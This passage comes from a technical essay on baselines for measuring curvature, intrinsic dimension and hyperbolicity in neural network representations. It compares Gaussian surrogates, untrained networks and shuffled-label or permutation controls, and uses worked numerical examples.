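The neatest solution mixes the real points instead of estimating their covariance. It subtracts the mean, replaces each point with a weighted sum of all N points, and adds the mean back. The weights come from a random N × N rotation matrix that keeps the mean at zero. The resulting surrogate points have exactly the same sample covariance as the data. If the real points are independent draws from a Gaussian, the surrogate set was just as likely to occur, so the comparison is fair for any N. In the forty-token example, real and surrogate points would both score about 0.009.

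All of these methods treat the points as independent, which is doubtful for tokens from a single prompt because neighbouring tokens tend to have related vectors.

### Surrogates for time series and neurons

The method comes from physics, where researchers faced a similar problem in detecting chaos. They estimated the dimension of an irregular signal and took a low value as a sign of a simple chaotic process. Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, pointed out that in short, noisy recordings, ordinary correlation between successive values can make the estimators indicate chaos where there is none. They proposed generating signals with the same correlations but no nonlinear structure, and estimating the dimension of those too.

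They could do this by fitting a linear model and running it, or by taking the Fourier transform of the recording and randomising the phases, which preserves the strength of every frequency exactly. The first method corresponds to drawing from an estimated covariance, and the second to mixing the real points. For signals with non-Gaussian values, they also considered a null model in which a linear Gaussian process passes through a fixed nonlinear function. One could do the same for ReLU layers by drawing a Gaussian cloud and reshaping each unit's values to match the real ones.

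Theiler and colleagues had the modest goal of detecting nonlinearity, which they considered much easier than identifying chaos. Similarly, it is much easier to show that a cloud isn't Gaussian than to show that it is curved. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, caution that limitations have emerged in a method that was meant to be foolproof.

Neuroscientists later extended the idea to recordings of many neurons at once. Such data are correlated across time, neurons and experimental conditions, and a striking pattern in the whole population may be an expected result of these correlations. Surrogate data that keep the correlations but are otherwise random can show whether they explain the pattern.

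### From a round cloud to one Gaussian per cluster

Matching the covariance is one of several possible levels of strictness for a null model. Each of the four surrogates in the table rules out an explanation that the one above it leaves open.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What a difference shows | What else could cause it besides curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian | number of dimensions | the data aren't a round Gaussian cloud | anisotropy, outliers, clusters |
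| Matched covariance | mean, variances, correlations | the data aren't Gaussian | uneven vector lengths, outliers, clusters |
| Matched covariance and lengths | the above, plus each point's distance from the mean | lengths and covariance together don't explain the value | clusters |
| One Gaussian per cluster | each cluster's size, mean and covariance | something within or between clusters isn't Gaussian | outliers or smaller groups within clusters |

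Researchers already use covariance-matched baselines to study how networks respond to small disturbances. They push a layer's activations in some direction and compare the effect with that of a push in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* notes that real activations aren't isotropic, which may explain some of the differences found with isotropic baselines. It therefore uses random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

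Matching the covariance isn't enough to isolate curvature, because transformer activations are clearly not Gaussian. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) compares two linear summaries of a transformer layer: the best linear prediction of its output from its input, and its average local slope. The two are identical for Gaussian inputs. Their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) is 0.98 on synthetic inputs with matched mean and covariance, but only 0.44 on real inputs. A sufficiently sensitive statistic will therefore separate real activations from matched Gaussian ones whether or not the real activations lie on a curved surface.

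Vector length is one likely source of such differences. In a round Gaussian cloud with 4,096 dimensions, lengths vary by only about 1%, but in LLaMA3-8B the embeddings of specific words are much longer than those of common ones. One can match the lengths by ranking the surrogate points and the real points by distance from the mean, then moving each surrogate point toward or away from the mean to match the distance of the real point with the same rank. This changes the covariance, so one has to adjust Σ and redraw until both the lengths and the covariance match. The surrogate then contains an outlier if the data do. If a single point causes trouble, it is simpler to remove it from the data before building any surrogates.

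The last surrogate in the table uses a separate mean and covariance for each class or cluster and draws the same number of points from each. The shortage of points is worse here, since a class with 50 images has at most 49 nonzero variances. With enough clusters, the surrogate would also reproduce the curvature one is trying to detect, because a chain of small flat blobs can follow a circle closely. The surrogate also keeps the cluster means and any tree they form, so there may still be a hierarchy among the clusters even if it gives the same δ as the real data.

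*SteerCheck* (2026) met a similar difficulty with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It compares the steering vector with three kinds of random direction. The loosest preserves only scale, the next stays within the top eight principal components, and the strictest uses the original data and estimation method but randomly flips the sign of each example's contribution. Even the strictest null can point partly in the same direction as the steering vector, so a null that stays very close to the data may retain some of the effect under test.

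### DNA models and a round baseline

Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er (2025), in *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings*, are among the few to compare δ in learned representations with a flat cloud. They object to the usual reference values, which come from a two-dimensional disc and sphere, because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. In their simulations, δ fell as the dimension rose in flat, spherical and hyperbolic spaces. Even in hyperbolic space, going from 2 dimensions to between 200 and 1,000 changed δ by as much as 0.2. They call this "emergent hyperbolicity".

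They therefore compared each set of embeddings with a round Gaussian cloud of the same dimension. For ordinary flat-space networks trained on 43 sets of DNA sequences, the final-layer embeddings had significantly lower δ than the baseline in 25 cases (p < 0.05). They then tested three large DNA language models on SINEs, short DNA elements that spread through genomes by copying. HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 had lower δ than the baseline (p < 0.01), but NT-500M had higher δ.

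Khan and colleagues suggest that the third result may stem from NT-500M's larger number of dimensions. But its baseline has the same number of dimensions, so dimension alone can't explain why they differ, whereas anisotropy can. A round cloud in 1,000 dimensions has an average relative δ of about 0.019, while a flat Gaussian cloud with the same number of dimensions and a PR of 20 has about 0.13. (Khan and colleagues' average is higher than a plain average because it takes the worst third point for each pair of points, but it depends on PR in much the same way.) A wide layer that varies along few of its directions would therefore have a higher δ than a round baseline, even without any difference in curvature or hierarchy. A surrogate with matched covariance would show whether this accounts for NT-500M's result.

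The two lower results are harder to attribute to anisotropy, which usually raises δ above the value for a round cloud. It lowers δ only in the extreme case where nearly all the variance lies along a single axis, because points on a line form a tree. Clusters are a more likely alternative. If two of the four points come from the same tight cluster, each of the other two is almost equally far from both, so the two largest sums are almost equal and δ is close to zero. Families of near-identical SINE copies would have this effect. Such families may well reflect evolutionary descent, but a low δ doesn't show whether the model has arranged them in a deeper tree.

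Outliers are another possibility. For the ordinary network trained on SINEs, the worst δ is 0.08 when scaled by the largest distance, and the average δ is 0.170 when scaled by the average distance. Since the average δ can't exceed the worst δ, the largest distance must be more than twice the average. In the earlier round cloud of 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, the largest distance was only about 1.35 times the average. The 0.08 is therefore partly due to a few distant sequences, and a surrogate with matched lengths would account for them.

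Khan and colleagues also built hyperbolic classifiers that beat equivalent flat ones on 37 of 42 datasets. However, a dataset's worst-case δ correlated only weakly with the improvement (−0.35 and −0.21 for two versions of the classifier). The classifiers' success is evidence that hyperbolic models are useful for DNA, but it doesn't show that δ measures what makes them useful.

### Intrinsic dimension in an image classifier

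In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known test with matched covariance. They counted dimensions in two ways and inferred curvature from the gap between the counts, rather than using δ.

They estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) with a method called TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, TwoNN finds the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points are spread evenly around it in d dimensions. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within a smaller ball of radius r₂/t is the ratio of the two volumes, so

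P(r₂/r₁ > t) = t⁻ᵈ

The density of points cancels out of the ratio between each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. Taking logarithms turns the distribution of this ratio into a straight line whose slope is the dimension d, and TwoNN fits that line to the ratios from all the points. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension but only 1.04 in 18, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its edge.

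TwoNN uses only each point's closest neighbours, so a gentle bend has little effect on it. Facco and colleagues obtained an estimate of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a Swiss roll. They also recommend repeating the estimate on smaller samples, where neighbours are farther apart. For a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate stayed at 2 over a range of sample sizes and rose only when the points were dense enough to resolve the noise. Such a plateau indicates a well-defined ID.

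The second count, PC-ID, is the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, Ansuini and colleagues found an ID of about 18 and a PC-ID of about 200. They also applied TwoNN to a Gaussian dataset they generated with the same covariance. The ID of the real data was low and stable as the sample size changed, whereas they describe the Gaussian's ID as two orders of magnitude larger and growing with the number of points. They concluded that the representations lie on curved surfaces.

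This argument needs the surrogate because ID and PC-ID can differ greatly even in flat data. TwoNN measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a Gaussian cloud with a large PR, the distances from a typical point follow a narrow bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.61/√PR times the mean. The nearest of 2,000 neighbours lies about 3.3 standard deviations below the mean, where the growth rate gives an estimated ID of about 5.8√PR. For a round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, this is roughly 370, although PC-ID is nearly 3,700. The tenfold gap is a sampling error. Comparing TwoNN on real data with TwoNN on a matched Gaussian largely avoids the problem, since both estimates use the same method and sample size.

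The calculation also explains why the surrogate's ID grows as points are added. The nearest neighbour then lies further down the tail of the curve, where the count rises faster. But the growth is slow. Even a round cloud that fills all 4,096 dimensions of this layer reaches an ID of only about 400 with 10,000 points, so the surrogate's ID can't have been a hundred times 18. Ansuini and colleagues' plot, with an axis labelled at 10 and 100, suggests that they may have meant an ID in the hundreds or close to it, which would still leave the real data far from Gaussian.

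A conference reviewer of *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019) asked how well defined intrinsic dimension is for real data, and noted that most earlier checks of the TwoNN estimator used spaces with fewer than 100 dimensions. The published paper reports accurate estimates for artificial data placed in a 100,000-dimensional space. This answers the concern about the number of units, because that number doesn't affect the distances between points. It doesn't show that TwoNN is accurate for data whose intrinsic dimension is high. The paper treats estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, and its estimate of 18 for the real data is below that limit.

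### Flat clusters with the same signature

A low, stable ID with a high PC-ID doesn't require a curved surface. Twelve flat Gaussian blobs can also produce this if each spans its own 18 directions, perpendicular to those of all the others, and their centres are far enough apart that a point's nearest neighbours are almost always in its own blob.

TwoNN then measures only flat 18-dimensional neighbourhoods and returns a value a little below 18, which changes little with sample size. The 12 blobs together span 12 × 18 = 216 directions, plus 11 for the differences between their centres, and PC-ID is about 200. A Gaussian with the same covariance merges them into one cloud with more than 200 dimensions, for which TwoNN returns roughly 80 with 2,000 points and about a tenth more with 10,000. This example qualitatively reproduces the pattern in VGG-16 without any bending.

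Clusters are a realistic alternative because classifiers are trained to separate categories. The stability of the real ID counts against one version of this explanation. If each of ImageNet's roughly 1,000 categories formed its own cluster, most points in a random sample of 1,000 images would not have two neighbours in the same cluster, and the estimated ID would jump. With a dozen broad clusters, most points would still have enough neighbours in their own cluster to keep the estimate stable. The matched Gaussian can't rule out these broad clusters, but a surrogate with one Gaussian per cluster could.

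A Gaussian cloud can have any set of variances, including a smoothly declining one, and remain flat. This weakens another argument by Ansuini and colleagues, who take the smooth decline of the eigenvalues, with no sharp drop, as a sign in itself that the data aren't linear. A sharp drop would suggest a flat subspace with a little noise around it, but a flat cloud need not produce one.

Researchers still use the inference from a dimension gap. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) studies what an attacker can learn about a network after recovering its hidden states up to a rotation. In one experiment, the states span 40 dimensions but have an ID of 7 to 8, and the paper interprets this gap as a sign of a narrow nonlinear layer. The interpretation is better supported here because the experiment includes a known nonlinear layer, and a one-layer control, with an ID of 62 and a span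 of 64, shows that the method doesn't produce a large gap by itself.

### Measuring the curvature directly

Even when a gap comes from bending, it doesn't measure how much bending there is. Every circle has an ID of 1 and a PC-ID of 2, but a circle of radius 1 has 100 times the curvature of one of radius 100.

Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, checked the connection in real networks. To get enough points close together, they made 1,024 slightly altered copies of each image by removing combinations of its faintest components. At each layer, they fitted a flat surface to the network's vectors for these copies, then quadratic terms for the bending away from it. These terms give the principal curvatures, whose average absolute value they call MAPC. As a positive control, they tested the method on spheres and ellipsoids, and the error approached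 zero as they added points.

In a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, curvature, measured by MAPC, rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. The relative gap, |PC-ID − ID|/ID, didn't track this rise. The gap was high in the first two layers, although curvature was low in the first and much higher in the second. Over the last three layers, the gap and curvature were weakly inversely related. The largest drop between neighbouring eigenvalues didn't track curvature either. It was similar in the first and last layers, where curvature differed by four orders of magnitude.

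Kaufman and Azencot nevertheless think their results confirm Ansuini and colleagues' conjecture that the representations are highly curved. But the sharpest late rise in curvature comes between the last hidden layer and the output, while Ansuini and colleagues based their conclusion on the last hidden layer. Kaufman and Azencot describe the curvature as relatively small, around 0.1, for most layers before the output.

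MAPC needs a baseline too. Curvature has units of one over length, so halving all of a layer's vectors doubles it without changing their shape. Part of the rise from layer to layer could therefore reflect scale. Noise also raises MAPC because it averages absolute values, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. The spheres and ellipsoids were two-dimensional, whereas image representations typically have an ID several times higher. A closer control would be a flat patch with the same ID, scale and noise as each layer's neighbourhoods, which would show how much curvature the method estimates when there is none.

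## Untrained networks

Curvature in a trained network may come from its architecture instead of its training. Comparing the network with an untrained one that has the same architecture and inputs can separate the two, whereas a Gaussian surrogate can't, because it is modeled only on the vectors the network produces.

### What random weights keep

An untrained network has the same number of layers, layer widths, nonlinear functions and normalisation layers as the trained one. It also receives the same inputs, with any clusters and outliers they contain. It lacks all the effects of training, which include both useful features and changes in the size of the weights, and therefore in the length and spread of the vectors.

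An untrained network's representations can be curved. The inputs may already be curved. For example, photographs of an object turning on a table trace a closed loop in pixel space. Random layers can then bend them further. Multiplying by a random matrix only stretches and rotates, so a flat surface stays flat, but the nonlinear function that follows can bend it. The function tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1, bends a line smoothly. ReLU turns a line into straight segments, with a corner wherever a unit switches on or off.

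A striking pattern in a model's hidden states can appear without any learning. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) plots every dimension of the hidden states across layers and finds a banded diamond lattice that looks the same for every prompt. The lattice also appears in language, vision and audio models with random weights, and training only makes it lopsided and uneven in density.

### A circle in a random network

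Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how much a random network bends its inputs. They describe random networks as an important null model for understanding trained ones. The inputs form a circle, and the networks have tanh units, typically 1,000 per layer. Each weight is random with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the previous layer, and each bias is random with variance σ_b².

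Take two nearby points on the circle. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by

χ₁ = σ_w² × average of (slope of tanh)²

where the average runs over the values that typically reach a unit. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime, in which nearby points converge and the circle shrinks towards a single point. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic regime, in which nearby points separate and the circle becomes a tangle. For a fixed bias variance, small weights give order and large weights give chaos. Biases favour order because they add the same vector to every input.

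Poole and colleagues measure the extrinsic curvature κ at each point of the curve, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. After an adjustment for the number of units, it changes from layer to layer as

κ²(next layer) = κ²/χ₁ + 3χ₂/χ₁²

Here χ₂ is the same average as χ₁ but with the second derivative of tanh, which measures how sharply tanh bends. The term κ²/χ₁ appears because enlarging a curve makes its bends gentler. The other term is the new bending that each layer adds. In the chaotic regime the two effects balance, so κ settles at a constant value while the curve's length grows exponentially. The curve therefore makes more and more turns, all about equally tight. The turns seem to tighten with depth in two-dimensional plots, which Poole and colleagues explain is an artefact of projecting a high-dimensional curve onto a plane.

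The table shows the results of these equations over ten layers with σ_b = 0.3, for a circle whose radius the network preserves. Total turning is the angle through which the curve's direction turns over one circuit, which is 360° for the original circle.

| Change over ten layers | σ_w = 1 (ordered, χ₁ ≈ 0.70) | σ_w = 4 (chaotic, χ₁ ≈ 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | × 0.17 | × 74 |
| Curvature at a point | × 9 | × 5 |
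| Total turning | × 1.5 | × 350 |

Curvature at a point rises more in the ordered network. Its curve remains a simple loop, but the loop is small, so its bends are tight. Someone who compared only curvature at a point would conclude that the ordered network bends its inputs more. Total turning is a more sensible measure because it doesn't depend on scale.

A tanh network has to fold the curve this way because its units can only output values between −1 and 1. *Statistical Neurodynamics of Deep Networks* (2018) makes the same argument and compares the folded curve to a Peano curve, which winds so densely that it fills a region of space.

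### Curvature around a single image

Kaufman and Azencot also measured MAPC, their average absolute principal curvature, in untrained image classifiers. The comparison depends partly on how they made altered copies of each image. They split each colour channel into singular components, which are simple patterns, ranked by strength, that add up to the channel. They then removed every possible combination of the ten weakest, which gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, most of them almost indistinguishable by eye.

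At a layer with D units, the flat surface fitted to these versions has d dimensions, where d is the layer's intrinsic dimension (ID), estimated from the whole dataset. The quadratic fit gives d principal curvatures for each of the other D − d directions, and MAPC is the mean absolute value of all d × (D − d) curvatures.

In VGG networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers, trained and untrained MAPC roughly matched over the first half of the network. In the second half, the untrained values fell sharply, faster in the deeper networks, and were essentially zero in the final layers. The trained values stayed level and then jumped at the output. In untrained ResNets, MAPC stayed constant until the final layer, where it dropped sharply. It may have stayed constant because each ResNet block adds its input to its output, so much of the representation passes through unchanged.

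The agreement in the first half means that the architecture and the inputs are enough to produce the trained values there. High curvature in an early VGG layer is therefore not evidence that the network learned a curved representation. The layer may still have learned something, since very different surfaces can have the same average curvature.

In the second half, training clearly changed MAPC, and the jump at the output isn't explained by that layer's narrowness alone. The output layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier has only ten units, but the untrained output layer is equally narrow and its MAPC is near zero. A narrow layer could raise MAPC because MAPC averages over all D − d directions, including those in which the surface doesn't bend. For example, a sphere of radius 1 has a MAPC of 1 in three dimensions but only 1/98 in a hundred, because it bends in only one of the 98 remaining directions.

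A value near zero is harder to interpret. The untrained layers may be flat, or they may map all 1,024 versions to almost the same vector. In theory, shrinking a curved surface raises its curvature, but a numerical fit may miss this because its quadratic terms are squares of the coordinates. When the coordinates are tiny, their squares are far smaller, and the fit may treat them as zero. Kaufman and Azencot (2024) found that one kind of attention layer gave almost identical outputs for all samples and curvature estimates of zero, so they measured other layers instead (*Analyzing Deep Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting via Manifold Learning*).

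Reporting each neighbourhood's radius alongside MAPC would help settle this. Their product has no units. A product of 0.001 means the surface departs from flatness by about 0.05% of the radius, whereas a product of 1 means it bends substantially.

### How the neighbourhood affects the result

The 1,024 versions of an image also limit what MAPC can measure. Since there are only 1,024, each combination must apply to all three colour channels at once. Removing a component then subtracts the same pattern from the image whatever else has been removed, so the versions are the corners of a flat ten-dimensional box in pixel space.

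MAPC at the input is only 0.00016 because of this construction, so the low value doesn't show that natural images lie on a flat surface. In later layers, MAPC measures how much the network bends this small box. It misses some bending because the versions include only the two ends of each edge. They can show whether opposite edges stay parallel, but not whether an edge curves in the middle.

The curvature estimate also depends on the size of the box. VGG and ResNet classifiers use ReLU, so they map the box to another flat shape unless some units switch on or off within it. If many units switch, as in a wide random network, a box a quarter as wide contains about a quarter as many switches. Each switch changes the surface's direction independently, so the total change in direction falls only by half. Half the change over a quarter of the distance gives twice the curvature. As the box shrinks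 further, the estimate keeps rising until hardly any units switch, and then drops to zero. Shrinking the box therefore does not reveal a single curvature value for a ReLU network.

Kaufman and Azencot chose this method after comparing it with two others. Each image's nearest neighbours in the dataset were too far apart. Small rotations, shears and shifts of the image also gave a sparser neighbourhood, and their curvature algorithm failed when they made these changes smaller. Their choice is reasonable because the algorithm needs closely spaced points, and the curvature estimates were stable when they repeated them on subsamples of the neighbourhood.

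The weakest components of an image are mostly fine detail and noise. Training may change how a network responds to noise without changing how it represents a rotated object. The difference in MAPC between trained and untrained networks is therefore evidence about how they respond to these faint changes. Comparing both networks on images rotated through the same range of angles would come closer to measuring what people usually mean by the curvature of an image representation.

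The forecasting study used a different neighbourhood, applying the quadratic fit to 100,000 data points, with no altered copies, in two transformer models that predict quantities such as road traffic. Before training, the profiles of ID and MAPC looked somewhat random. Both approached their final shape within about five epochs (passes through the training data). Training therefore causes the change, mostly in the early epochs.

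### Dimension before training

Ansuini and colleagues inferred curvature from the gap between PC-ID and ID. They also measured both quantities in a VGG-16 network with random weights. ID stayed almost constant across the layers of this untrained network, whereas in the trained network it rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. The profile of PC-ID was qualitatively the same in both networks.

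PC-ID therefore reveals little about training, which clearly affects ID. The gap between the two is also weaker evidence of learned curvature, because it must have existed before training, when ID was low in every layer and PC-ID already followed its usual profile. Training did change the size of the gap by raising ID in the intermediate layers and lowering it in the last hidden layer.

Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the ID stays constant because each random layer acts roughly as a rotation, which preserves the low ID of the input images. But a layer can preserve ID and still bend its inputs. For example, the circle in a chaotic random network remains one-dimensional even as it tangles and spreads over more and more principal components. We would therefore expect a constant ID from either kind of layer, provided there are enough points to trace the bends.

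The low starting value depends on the images. Ansuini and colleagues suspected that it came from properties such as brightness, which vary a lot between images but don't help to identify objects. To test this, they added a random amount of brightness to each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The ID of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these pictures showed the early rise in ID, but the same network trained on the original digits did not. An untrained network's ID profile on one set of images may therefore be a poor baseline for another set.

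### Choosing the random weights

Different ways of drawing random weights can give different baselines. The most important choice is the scale of the weights. As the table shows, raising σ_w from 1 to 4 in a tanh network turns a shrinking loop into a tangle.

In random ReLU networks, by contrast, the expected length of a curve falls slightly under He initialisation, the standard choice for these networks, which sets the variance of each weight to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) proved this in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*. Earlier papers had claimed that random ReLU networks lengthen curves exponentially with depth. Hanin and colleagues traced that claim partly to a missing factor of 2 in a published formula and partly to unrealistically large weights.

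Multiplying the weights and biases by c multiplies the expected length by c once for every layer. With c = 1.1 and twenty layers, the curve becomes 6.7 times longer. If the network has no biases, this only enlarges the final vectors, so the shape of the representation stays the same, but MAPC falls to about 15% of its former value.

Normalisation layers can remove such differences in scale, but batch normalisation does not do so by default in an untrained network run in test mode. It rescales each unit using a mean and variance recorded during training. Standard software initially sets these to 0 and 1, so the layer leaves its input essentially unchanged. A researcher can fix this by first passing some data through the network so that the layer records realistic values.

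The best baseline is the model's own weights from the start of training, if the developers saved them, because they differ from the final weights only through training. Checkpoints saved during training also show when the curvature changed. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* uses Pythia-2.8B's checkpoints to show that the model's token paths are highly curved in every layer at the start of training and straighten as training proceeds.

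Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so it can show whether the sizes alone explain the curvature. It is useful when training has made the weights much larger or smaller, because a freshly initialised network would then also differ from the trained one in scale. However, trained weight matrices may stretch their inputs strongly along a few directions, and shuffling tends to even this out. To avoid this, one can keep each matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches) and randomise only the directions.

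Whichever weights one chooses, a single random draw doesn't show how much the result varies. Hanin and colleagues averaged over 500 initialisations for each architecture in one experiment. Kaufman and Azencot used ten seeds for their trained ResNet18 but don't say how many they used for the untrained networks. Poole and colleagues found that wider layers gave smaller fluctuations, so large models may need fewer draws, but checking this still takes several.

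A trained and an untrained network will usually also differ in anisotropy, which is enough to change four-point hyperbolicity. If a trained layer has a participation ratio (PR) of 20, its untrained counterpart has a PR of 500, and both clouds are Gaussian, their average relative δ will be about 0.13 and 0.03. Comparing each network with its own Gaussian surrogate of matched covariance corrects for this difference. If the trained layer has a relative δ of 0.10 against 0.13 for its surrogate, and the untrained layer has 0.03 against 0.03, then training has produced some structure that the covariance doesn't explain. The raw values of 0.10 and 0.03 alone would suggest that training made the layer less tree-like.

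### Untrained transformers

In a transformer, the random baseline depends on the balance between self-attention and feed-forward layers. Self-attention mixes information between tokens and, with random weights, tends to make their vectors more alike. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, can push the vectors apart again if their weights are large enough to make the layers chaotic. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) shows that these effects can balance with tanh units, keeping tokens distinct at any depth, but cannot with ReLU. Chaotic feed-forward layers also make training unstable, so an initialisation chosen for stable training may leave the token vectors nearly identical in the deepest layers.

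Self-attention's mixing of tokens also affects anisotropy. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) examines untrained layers and links anisotropy to how sharply self-attention focuses on particular tokens. An isotropic point cloud would therefore be a poor substitute for an untrained transformer.

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) measured curvature in three small language models (GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5), both trained and with random weights. They averaged the token vectors of each prompt at each layer and measured the angle between successive steps from layer to layer. In the trained models, the average angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41° to 48°) for prompts that require several steps of reasoning and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15° to 18°) for simple rewordings such as "cat" and "a cat". With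 random weights, the differences between types of prompt fell below 0.05 radians and were not statistically significant.

The control shows that the difference depends on trained weights, but not that the models are responding to reasoning. The prompts also differ in wording and perhaps in length, and a trained model could respond to either. For the untrained models, Pandey and colleagues report only the difference between the two kinds of prompt, not the angles themselves. If each random layer moved the vector in an independent direction, the angle would be close to 90° for every prompt. Training would then have straightened the paths for both kinds of prompt, but less for reasoning, which is different from reasoning adding curvature.

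The control used a single random initialisation, as did the one in Yang and colleagues' hyperbolicity atlas. The numbers are also worth checking because the caption of a figure about a separate result, on how the meanings of ambiguous words diverge, refers to "mock data". The code is public, so others can rerun the measurement with more initialisations and report the untrained angles in full.

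## Shuffled labels and permuted activations

An untrained network can't show which part of training gave a representation its geometry. Shuffling lets a researcher break one relationship, such as the link between images and their labels, while keeping the rest. But a shuffle is informative only if it changes something the statistic depends on. Otherwise the shuffled value will match the real one whatever the data look like.

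### Four inputs and two units

Suppose a layer with two units responds to four words as in the "Original" column below. The other columns show the same activations after three operations.

| Input | Original | Units swapped | Rotated by 45° | Unit 2 permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 2) |
| cat | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2.12, 0.71) | (1, 4) |
| car | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (3.54, 0.71) | (2, 1) |
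| bus | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (4.95, 0.71) | (3, 3) |
| PR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| δ_rel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.586 |

The original points lie on a line, 1.41 apart. Their three sums of distances are 2.83, 5.66 and 5.66, so δ is zero.

Swapping the units reflects the line but leaves every distance the same, because a distance adds up the squared differences over all units and the order of addition doesn't matter. Rotating the space also preserves every distance, even though it changes the units so much that the second now has the same value for every word. Reordering the inputs, for example by listing bus before dog, only reorders the table of distances. None of these operations can change δ, the participation ratio (PR) or an estimate of intrinsic dimension (ID). They are still useful for checking code, since a program that gives a different δ after a rotation has a bug, unless it sampled different quadruples.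 Reordering can change trajectory curvature, which depends on the order of the tokens.

Permuting the second unit's values separately from the first's has a much larger effect. Each unit keeps the same four values, but the points now form a square. δ_rel rises from zero, the lowest value possible for straight-line distances, to 0.586, the highest, although the points are flat both before and after the permutation.

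Suppose dog and cat have the label "animal" and car and bus have the label "vehicle". The average distance is 1.41 within a class and 2.83 between classes. If cat and car exchange labels, the average within a class rises to 2.83 and the average between classes falls to 2.12. The classes no longer match the geometry, but δ is still zero because reassigning labels doesn't move the points.

The rule also applies to entire training runs. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured how many random directions in the space of weights a network needs to reach 90% of its usual performance. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same random order left this number at 750, because these networks don't treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. Shuffling the labels raised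 it to 190,000.

| Operation | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the inputs | all distances | the order of the inputs | a path through successive inputs is straight or curved |
| Reorder the units, in the same way for every input | all distances | the position of each unit | neighbouring units respond alike |
| Rotate the space | all distances | each unit's own values | individual units have a special role |
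| Permute each unit's values separately | each unit's exact values, so its mean and variance | correlations, clusters, outlying points, curved surfaces | the units vary together |
| Permute the values along each principal component separately | the mean and, approximately, the covariance | clusters, most outlying points, curved surfaces | the data have structure beyond their covariance |
| Reassign labels after training | all distances and the class sizes | the link between points and labels | the geometry matches the classes or a hierarchy |
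| Retrain on shuffled labels | the architecture and the inputs | the link between inputs and labels during training | the geometry depends on learnable labels |

### Permuting each unit separately

Separate permutation is a less strict control than it looks, because it removes the correlations between units, which cause much of the anisotropy in a typical layer. It does keep every unit's values exactly, including the zeros that ReLU produces, which a Gaussian surrogate doesn't preserve.

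Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with Gaussian activations of equal variance, and correlations between the units reduce its PR to 20. Permuting each unit separately raises the PR to about 1,000, which reduces the average relative δ to about a seventh of its original value. The real layer therefore looks much less tree-like than its baseline, although the only difference is that its units are correlated. In the four-word example, δ moved in the opposite direction, so even the sign of the difference is weak evidence about curvature.

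Some anisotropy remains after the permutation because each unit keeps its variance. If one unit has a far larger variance than the others, the permuted cloud is still stretched along that unit's axis. The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. In the rotated version of the example, all the variation is in the first unit, so permuting each unit separately only reorders the four points and δ stays at zero.

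A better shuffle rotates the data onto their principal components, permutes the values along each component separately, and rotates back. The components are uncorrelated, so the permutation roughly preserves the covariance and hence the anisotropy. Like a Gaussian cloud of matched covariance, this surrogate needs many more points than dimensions. Unlike the Gaussian, it keeps the shape of the distribution along each component, but if an input is extreme along many components at once, the permutation scatters its extreme values over many points. As with the Gaussian, a difference between the real data and the surrogate can still come from clusters or outliers rather than curvature.

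### Two uses of shuffled labels

"Shuffled labels" can refer to two experiments. In the one that needs less compute, the researcher keeps a trained network's activations fixed and reassigns the labels. This can test a claim that the geometry matches a set of categories, for example that words close together in a dictionary's hierarchy have nearby vectors. If the match is just as good after the researcher moves the words to random places in the hierarchy, the claim fails.

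Shuffling the labels can't test whether the vectors are hyperbolic, because δ doesn't depend on the labels and is identical for every shuffle. A paper that reports both a low δ and a good match to a hierarchy needs a separate baseline for each result, since shuffled labels provide one only for the match.

In the other experiment, the researcher shuffles the labels and trains a new network on them. The network can only memorise which label goes with which image, because there is no rule to learn. Retraining does change the activations, so it can affect δ or any other curvature score. The experiment tests whether the geometry depends on the labels being predictable from the inputs.

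### Intrinsic dimension with random labels

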